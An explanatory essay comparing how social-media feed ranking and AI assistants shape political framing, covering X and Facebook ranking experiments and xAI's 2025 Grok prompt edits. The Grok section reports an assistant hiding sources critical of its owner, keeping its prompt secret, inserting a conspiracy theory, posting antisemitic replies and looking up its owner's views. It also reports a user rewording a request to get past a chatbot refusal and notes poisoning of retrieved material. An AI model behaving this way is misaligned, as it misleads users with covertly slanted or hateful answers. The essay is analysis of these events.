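# Who controls political framing when people ask AI assistants instead of scrolling feeds

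## How feeds and assistants each shape political framing

Political framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that a particular reading of it seems natural. On social media, this happens partly through feed ranking, the automated selection and ordering of posts that other people wrote. Conversational AI assistants instead compose an answer to a user's question. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, the assistant on the social network X. Both feeds and assistants affect what a person takes an issue to be about, but they do so at different stages between the source material and the screen, and different people influence each stage.

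### Framing, agenda-setting and falsehood

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting certain aspects of "a perceived reality" and making them easier to notice and remember in a text, so as to promote a certain view of the matter. That view can cover the problem, its cause, who deserves moral blame and the remedy, though a given text may supply only some of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

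What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it emphasises. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Among those told that the safe option would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it.

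Political arguments rarely differ only in presentation. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) complain that researchers often speak of framing when one message discusses financial risks and another discusses social consequences. Those messages also differ in content, and a definition that broad makes nearly all persuasion count as framing. The objection is fair for laboratory work, but the broad definition still seems more useful for assistants, because whoever shapes an answer can change its wording and content together, and the reader sees only the result.

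Agenda-setting is the tendency of audiences to think an issue important because the media give it prominence. It concerns whether people think about an issue, while framing concerns how they think about it. A news programme that runs a tariff story every night is setting an agenda. Scheufele and Tewksbury's example of framing is a report that ties tax policy to unemployment, and so suggests that the way to judge a tax is by its effect on jobs. (The boundary is not settled. They note that Maxwell McCombs, a founder of agenda-setting research, treats framing as a refined version of it.)

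False information is a separate problem from framing. A fact-checker can correct an answer that gives the wrong tariff rate on steel, but may find nothing to correct in one that leads with steel jobs and leaves grocery prices to the last line. Entman observed that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most of their audience unable to weigh a situation evenly.

### How a feed reaches the screen

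Feed software begins by gathering candidates. From millions of recent posts it pulls some hundreds or thousands, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers whose posts have interested similar users. A model then estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it or hide it. Engineers attach a weight to each reaction, and the score is the weighted sum:

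score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … − wₙ × P(hide)

Changing the weights in a feed's ranking can change which political posts appear first, even if the posts themselves stay the same. Suppose a chart of tariff costs has a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and an angry post about foreign cheating has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the chart ranks higher, with a score of 0.07 to the angry post's 0.05. If an engineer raises the weight on replies to 10, the angry post ranks higher, with 0.32 to the chart's 0.16.

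Filters remove posts from blocked accounts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that break platform rules or local law. Some platforms do part of this filtering before the scoring. The software then sorts the remaining posts, spaces out those by the same author, and inserts advertisements. X has published code for its version of these stages.

### How an assistant's answer comes about

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model tends to present arguments that are common in that text more fluently and in more detail than rare ones. In post-training, staff and contractors write or rate sample answers, often with help from other models, and developers train the model further to favour the kinds of answers that score well. Habits such as declining to endorse a candidate come largely from this stage.

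The other steps happen while people use the product. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, while retraining takes far longer. Edits to the system prompt changed Grok's political answers in 2025. In retrieval, the product fetches web pages during a conversation. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 election answers from seven AI products, or about ten per answer.

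Memory lets the assistant use earlier conversations to adapt new answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, notes that ChatGPT draws on past conversations even when the user never asked it to remember anything. Even with memory off, models can often see a user's full name and rough location. Generation comes last. The model writes the answer piece by piece with some randomness, so the same question rarely produces the same text twice.

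Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, says in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources.

### One question, and who can change the reply

Take the question of whether tariffs should rise. The table follows it through both systems.

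| Step | Who can turn the lever | What it can change on tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Feed:** gathering posts | Users, by following and blocking; posters and publishers, by what they write; platform staff, by how many strangers' posts they admit | Whether steelworkers, importers or economists are in the pool at all |
| **Feed:** predicting engagement | The owner and staff, through the weights; users, through past clicks | Whether the price chart or the angry post scores higher |
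| **Feed:** filtering | Platform staff; governments, through removal orders | Whether a given post can appear |
| **Feed:** ordering | The owner and staff; users, where the platform offers a chronological feed | Which view comes first and how often it recurs |
| **Assistant:** training text | The developer's staff; publishers, by licensing or withholding their work | Which arguments about trade come fluently |
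| **Assistant:** post-training | The owner, staff and raters; governments, through rules on political answers | Whether the answer takes a side, sets out several or declines |
| **Assistant:** system prompt | The owner, and any employee with access | Standing terms, such as "import tax" or "protection for industry" |
| **Assistant:** retrieval | Staff, who set up the search; publishers and campaigns, who write the pages | Whose figures the answer relies on |
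| **Assistant:** memory | Users, knowingly or not; staff, who design it | Whether factory jobs or grocery bills come first |
| **Assistant:** generation | Users, by how they word the question; staff, through the model's settings | The final wording, order and omissions |

A platform owner who wants users to see tariffs as protection for workers can rank posts that make that case higher, but only if someone has written them. An assistant's owner doesn't need such posts, because the assistant writes the answers. One answer might begin, "Higher tariffs would shield steel plants from subsidised foreign rivals, though shoppers would pay somewhat more." Another might begin, "Higher tariffs would raise prices for households, though some steel plants would gain." Both would pass a fact-check because they state the same facts, but the first presents the problem as foreign competition and the second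 as the cost of living.

Both versions also limit the remedy to raising tariffs or leaving them alone. They omit subsidies, retraining and trade negotiations, partly because of how the user asked the question. Entman describes a similar narrowing before the 1991 Gulf War, when American news presented two options, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war, and hardly mentioned negotiation.

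Outsiders also influence what the assistant says, mainly through the material it retrieves. Campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, reprinted from the New York Times. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) relays a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, about "algorithmic poisoning", which means planting material to skew what models produce.

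### What changes when the system writes the words

A feed shows many items, usually with a name on each. Someone who scrolls through ten posts on tariffs can notice that they conflict and can discount the one from a steel lobbyist. An assistant's answer blends its sources into one voice. It may include links, but readers have to follow them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of all respondents across 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* sets that 4% beside a figure for active users, which makes it look as if almost no users check. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the share among users is a little under half, and the majority mostly rely on the answer alone.

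The Reuters Institute notes that people often come across news on social media by accident, whereas they ask a chatbot for it deliberately. Scheufele and Tewksbury suggest that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing probably needs attention, though they report only mixed experimental support. If they are right, feeds are well suited to making tariffs seem urgent to people who weren't thinking about them. An assistant seldom brings tariffs to anyone's mind, but people who ask about them are already giving them the attention that framing probably needs.

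People also frame an issue by how they word their question. Someone who asks "Should tariffs rise?" is asking for a verdict, while someone who asks "What are tariffs costing my family?" has already defined the problem as household costs. The Princeton researchers used a more open question in their audit. They asked how the tariffs had affected the country, so the answer could begin with almost any group's gains or losses.

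Posts in a feed are usually public, so opponents can reply to them and journalists can quote them, but an assistant's answer goes to one person, and a rival campaign has no way of knowing there is something to rebut. Because researchers can't see these answers either, they mostly query models through the API, the programming interface for developers. The Algorithms+Elections Project objects that this misses the consumer app's system instructions, search tools and memory, so its researchers accessed volunteers' own accounts instead.

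These contrasts are not absolute. Feeds now carry AI-written posts and replies, and search engines put AI summaries above their links, so a person can get an AI-written answer without choosing to ask an assistant.

### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only 8% said they use them for election information in Pew's survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

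*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives more detail from the same survey. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots this way, compared with 4% of older adults. Among these users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The survey included only 427 such users, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

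Other surveys give much higher numbers. The Algorithms+Elections Project puts the range at 8% to 40% of adults "depending on how you ask", with the upper figure from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Pew asked only about chatbots, the 2026 elections and what people were doing at the time. More people would naturally say yes to a question about any AI tool or any past use. Some surveys also measure intentions rather than behaviour. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May the polling firm Change Research found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The 8% is probably the best estimate of deliberate use during the campaign, but it is a poor estimate of total exposure, since 65% of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results.

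*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes two datasets in which political questions made up 5% to 18% of queries. Most of those questions were factual, such as when an election takes place, so they left little room for framing.

Far more people get news from feeds than from chatbots. Across 48 markets, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The Reuters Institute reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette adds that use is not rising in the United States or Britain. People who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, and use is above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). These users may be harder to sway than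 the average voter, or they may have more questions.

### Who gains control

One view is that assistants concentrate framing power. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 44% of adults in Pew's survey used ChatGPT and 49% used any chatbot, so most American chatbot users seem to use one company's product. Large feeds also belong to a handful of companies, but feed owners have lacked an assistant company's control over the wording people read and its ability to change that wording in millions of private conversations at once.

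Voters' own accounts suggest instead that users and sources have some control over framing. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude refused at first, but when she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it recommended the incumbent mayor. Rewording her request got her past a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model. In the same article, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, says the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and online, which would give some of the power to whoever publishes most. Spreading control this way may not be healthy. In the NPR report, Batista worries that an assistant strengthens the view a user already leaned towards, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about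 the world".

On a more hopeful view, assistants moderate partisan framing. Feed ranking favours posts that provoke reactions, while an assistant can put the best case for each side in one answer. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and Velez asks critics to consider the alternative, since few voters would otherwise spend hours on research. But Entman's work suggests that scattering opposing facts through a text does not give readers a second frame. Somebody also has to decide which positions count as sides. An even-handed answer on tariffs may cover jobs and prices but leave out retraining and foreign policy. If developers decide which sides to include, even assistants that moderate framing concentrate control over it in a few companies, which choose where the middle lies.

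Much of the disagreement is about whether an edit by the assistant's owner still shows in the answer when the user's wording, the user's history and the retrieved pages all favor an opposing framing.

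## X's feed-ranking experiment: what ranking did to users' opinions

Feeds offer a cleaner test of an owner's influence than assistants do, because in 2023 X let every user choose between two feeds on the same platform. The "For you" tab reordered posts and added some from strangers. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used that choice to test whether ranking changes users' opinions. Ranking slightly changed opinions on some subjects, but only among people who switched the algorithm on.

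### How the experiment worked

The polling company YouGov recruited American panel members who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed an opening survey. The main sample is the 4,965 who also completed a closing survey in August or September. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. YouGov then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and paid them $2.50 for using it and completing the closing survey.

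This amounts to two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, some stayed there and others switched the algorithm on. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, some stayed and others switched it off. The researchers compared people only with others who had started on the same feed:

effect of switching on = average for those assigned the algorithm − average for those assigned the chronological feed (chronological starters only)

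The result is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning that it compares people by the feed they were assigned, even if they switched back to their old one. Few seem to have switched, since 85% said in the closing survey that they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some participants ran a Chrome extension that recorded which feed they were on, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed.

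The extension also saved the first 100 posts a person would see under each setting. At the start, 784 people ran it, and 599 ran it at the end. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, labelled the posts as liberal or conservative and sorted the accounts behind them into types such as news outlets and political activists. Human annotators evaluated its labels. Separately, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed.

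### What changed when users switched the algorithm on

Users who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). All three intervals are wide, with lower bounds not far above zero.

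| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | Shares Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

(Rounding explains small mismatches with the differences above. The column on priorities gives an average score, since a person could share some of them and not others.)

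Because a survey with many questions will usually turn up a few differences by chance, the researchers merged all the questions on policy and current news into one index. People who switched the algorithm on scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on this index than those who stayed on the chronological feed, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

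Ranking did not change users' partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the opposing one. The estimate was −0.004 SD. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

The question on priorities comes close to measuring agenda-setting. The questions on Trump and Ukraine are closer to measuring framing, since participants were judging subjects that most would already have known about. But the researchers labelled posts by political side and account type, and did not record how each post framed its subject, so the experiment can't show which frames changed users' opinions.

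The algorithmic feed had a fairly mild conservative tilt. Conservative posts were about 20% more common than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one in the algorithmic feed, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The mix of account types changed more than the political balance. Posts from news organisations fell by 58%, from 27% of the feed to 11%, while posts from political activists rose by 27%, with increases for both liberal and conservative activists.

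Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion, though the sample is too small to be sure. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, even though their feeds changed more. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. The researchers suggest that Republicans and independents were readier to accept conservative messages, which seems right.

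### Why switching it off changed nothing

Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who switched it off differed by 0.017 SD from those who kept it, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Of the users who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative political activists. A user who later turns the algorithm off still gets posts from every account they followed while it was on.

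The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithmic feed. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This difference did not exist before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

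The averages in the table fit this account. The three groups that used the algorithm before or during the study gave similar answers, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently.

Still, the explanation has gaps. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed in ways that affected their reactions, such as wanting more control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality. The effect on following was also smaller than the effect on opinion. In every 100 people, 3.7 more followed conservative accounts, while 5.5 more called the Trump investigations unacceptable. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true figures could be equal, but following probably accounts for only part of the effect, and some opinions may simply have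 persisted.

Another problem is that the algorithmic feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithmic one before. If exposure has a lasting effect on opinions, some of them should already have shown it. Perhaps the 2023 algorithm differed from the one they had used. A direct test would switch people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and then back, but no group in this experiment did that.

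### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The best-known earlier evidence pointed to no political effect. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) from Princeton SPIA, part of the lead researcher's university.

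*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that in people's Facebook feeds, uncivil content fell by almost half and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People also spent much less time on both platforms. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

The Facebook experiment tested only what happens when people leave the algorithm, and on that point its results agree with X's. Nobody has tested the reverse on Facebook by giving a ranked feed to people who have never had one. The Facebook participants kept their friends, pages and groups, so the explanation based on followed accounts could apply to them too, but this hasn't been tested.

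A companion experiment gives some evidence against that explanation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. If those connections sustain people's opinions, seeing less from them should have had some effect, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed. However, users still saw about two-thirds of the like-minded material, and the cut lasted only about three months.

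Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people left Facebook, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. One from 2018 reduced polarisation. Another from 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, though that result missed its preregistered threshold for significance.

X is also far more political than Facebook. About half the posts in the X study were political, while links to political news made up about 4% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the 2020 campaign. The Facebook measure is narrower, but the difference still suggests a large gap. A ranking change on Facebook mostly reorders nonpolitical posts.

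Meta's involvement is another reason for some caution. The company could reject study designs only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor whose job was to assess the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" and reduced the researchers' independence by doing so. Meta's influence affects the choice of questions more than the accuracy of the findings.

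### Re-ranking hostile posts

Another experiment on X did change affective polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered the "For you" feed before the user saw it, without X's help. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

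The study included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feed, one group had hostile posts moved far down the feed for a week, and saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. Another group had extra hostile posts inserted and saw 23% more. The day after the study ended, participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. These shifts are small on a 100-point scale, and sound larger when Piccardi and colleagues equate them to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling.

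Gauthier and colleagues varied whether people had X's own algorithm, which changed many things at once because the algorithm showed more entertainment, more activists and fewer news outlets. The browser extension changed only how much people saw of the posts most likely to make them dislike the other side, and almost removed those posts for one group. Ranking can therefore change how people feel about the opposing party if someone designs it to, though the difference between X's two ordinary feeds in 2023 was apparently too small or too mixed to have that effect.

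When opinions are measured may matter too. In Milli and colleagues' *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), people felt worse about their political opponents right after reading posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected. The browser experiment also changed people's anger and sadness while they scrolled, but these effects were gone by the closing survey. Its effect on warmth lasted at least until the next day, and nobody measured it after that.

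Ranking may also change what people choose to write, as Milli and colleagues point out about the Facebook study. If angry posts win more readers, politicians and activists will probably write more of them, and people on chronological feeds will see those posts too. None of these experiments can measure this effect by moving a few thousand users from one feed to another, so they could understate the influence of ranking.

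### Did the owner intend the tilt?

The X experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform and about a year before he endorsed Trump. It doesn't show that Musk tilted the feed, because it provides no evidence about anyone's intentions and a similar tilt existed before he arrived.

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample on the personalised feed, using posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Their measure was:

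amplification = (share of personalised users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

A value of 100% means that ranking doubled a party's reach. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one, while in Germany the difference was not significant. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in Britain the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, which can happen because members of a party reach overlapping audiences. The researchers, several of whom worked for Twitter, did not identify the cause of the pattern.

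One possible cause is that the algorithm counts arguing as a sign of interest. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024. The algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with users' stated values, and the clash was much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so Democrats who reply to conservative posts to argue with them may be shown more such posts.

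This mechanism would produce a conservative tilt without anyone planning one. But the evidence is thin, consisting of 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Confirming it would not rule out deliberate changes as well.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, takes a similar view in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the effects came from amplifying engaging content rather than from "direct ideological persuasion". He may well be right about the algorithm's purpose, but users' opinions did move, and it makes little difference to those users whether anyone intended it.

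### How far the result reaches

The main weakness is that all the evidence that ranking moved opinions comes from only 1,206 people, those who started on the chronological feed. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than other participants, and they had changed the default setting. Participants also knew which feed they were using, although not what the researchers expected to find. The result on the combined index is fairly solid, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

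The result also covers only one platform in one summer. X can change its ranking at any time, and has since given Grok a part in it. More recent audits suggest that some tilt remained in late 2024. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the presidential election. A language model played one of 14 types of voter on each account. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning posts overall but not left-leaning ones.

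*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reports a more symmetrical pattern during the 2024 campaign. Left-leaning test accounts saw more of left-leaning figures and less of Musk, while right-leaning accounts saw the reverse partisan pattern. But this audit compared partisan accounts with politically balanced ones, so it shows how X adapted to each side and could not detect a tilt that affected all the accounts equally. Neither audit measured users' opinions, and it is unknown whether X's feed still changes them or by how much.

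### What control by ranking consists of

A newspaper editor selects stories, orders them and changes the text. Ranking lets a platform's owner only select and order posts, and only indirectly, because staff set a goal such as more replies and the political result depends on what people post and how others react. This makes ranking an imprecise way to promote a particular frame, since users have to supply the posts.

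X's owner controls the default feed setting, which three-quarters of participants in the experiment were using. Staff also decide how much space news organisations get compared with activists, and how often users see accounts they don't follow. Showing users these accounts may be the most lasting form of control, because a user who follows one keeps receiving its posts under any ranking.

An owner with no political motive is still responsible for the result of the ranking. Once the owner knows that the weights favour one side or the angriest voices, leaving them alone is also an editorial decision. On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, researchers found that ranking by engagement amplified toxic political posts around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a fairly simple redesign reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable.

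## Grok's altered instructions in 2025

Staff at xAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, can change the assistant's answers by editing a page or two of text, and they did so repeatedly in 2025. Some edits caused a scandal within hours, while others shifted Grok's political answers over several weeks and drew less attention.

### Why a few lines reach every answer

A system prompt is ordinary text, mostly plain sentences. Each time someone asks a question, the operator's software places the prompt ahead of it and passes both to the model, along with any retrieved pages. The answer depends on all of this:

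answer ~ P(text | system prompt, retrieved pages, question; model weights)

The model weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and are unrelated to the weights in a feed's ranking score. Retraining changes those numbers, while a prompt edit changes only the input, so every answer after the edit goes live depends on the new text. The model tends to follow that text because post-training has taught it to treat text in that position as instructions.

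| | Editing the prompt | Retraining the model | Retuning a feed ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Minutes | Days to months | Hours to weeks, since engineers usually try changes on some users first |
| **Cost** | Almost nothing | Specialist staff, new training examples and computing power | Engineers' time |
| **Precision** | Can single out one person or topic, but often has side effects | Shifts habits across many answers, and is hard to confine to one topic | Changes how often kinds of posts appear, but not their wording |
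| **Traces** | A readable sentence, which users can sometimes get the model to repeat | Different answers, with no sentence to find | Different feeds, which vary between users anyway |

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within about a week, users found a line in its search instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. An employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that staff removed the line once users pointed it out.

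Of all the year's edits, this one came closest to framing by omission. It excluded one side's evidence before Grok wrote anything, without telling Grok what to conclude, so someone who asked about misinformation on X could have received an answer and links that looked normal. Users found the line because they could get Grok to show its prompt. Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should", but The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin called that instruction a precaution against the text slipping into answers by accident.

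The same month, staff made a more routine change to the prompt after Grok answered that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. They added a line telling it to reply that "as an AI you are not allowed to make that choice", according to Futurism's *Get Grokked*, and promised a permanent fix once they had found the cause.

Another change in Grok's answers is harder to explain. In April, when The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both answered that the question was hard to settle, even when the reporter reworded it. xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden adjustment. Different search results might also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone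 called for openness about controls other than the prompt.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. For several hours, Grok's answers to unrelated questions brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly amplified. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a shortstop's statistics. Grok supplied them, then began discussing attacks on white farmers. Other users got similar replies when they asked about HBO's name changes or a wrestling match.

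xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It did not publish the wording or say who was responsible. Grok's own output was that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", even in answers to unrelated questions. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* relays this with the warning that a model is not a reliable witness about itself. The quotation would explain the off-topic replies, but models can also invent an explanation to fit what they have just written.

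On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same edit. The Decoder suggests that the edit had told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general. If so, an instruction meant for answers about South Africa also changed answers about the Holocaust.

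xAI announced three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. The company would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code along with a dated history of changes. It would add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The second remedy repaired a process that had already failed twice, since reviewers had missed the February line and whoever made the May edit had got around them.

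heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the first published prompts as mostly technical, with no evidence of political influence. That was reassuring about the prompts xAI chose to show, but by then it had already removed the offending instruction.

### July: media bias, "politically incorrect" claims and MechaHitler

In June, Grok answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk, its owner, publicly accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July its instructions had been edited again, and now told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reports that the instructions also told it to assume some media information was biased, and that users were noticing a tilt to the right in its answers. In one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think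 tank.

Late on 7 July, an update restored a set of old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's staff then tested the instructions piece by piece and blamed three. One included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

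None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo whatever a thread contained, including hate speech. Press accounts put more weight on the newer line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI withdrew for a few days. Both may have contributed, but outsiders couldn't check because they couldn't rerun the whole system as it stood on 8 July.

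Musk seems to have found the prompt frustrating to work with. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through it, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). His remedy was a new foundation model, meaning the underlying model before any instructions are added.

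### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. Two days later the software developer Simon Willison asked it to name, in one word, the side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, with the note that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". The answer was "Israel". Another user's attempt led to a search for Grok's own earlier statements instead, and to the answer "Palestine".

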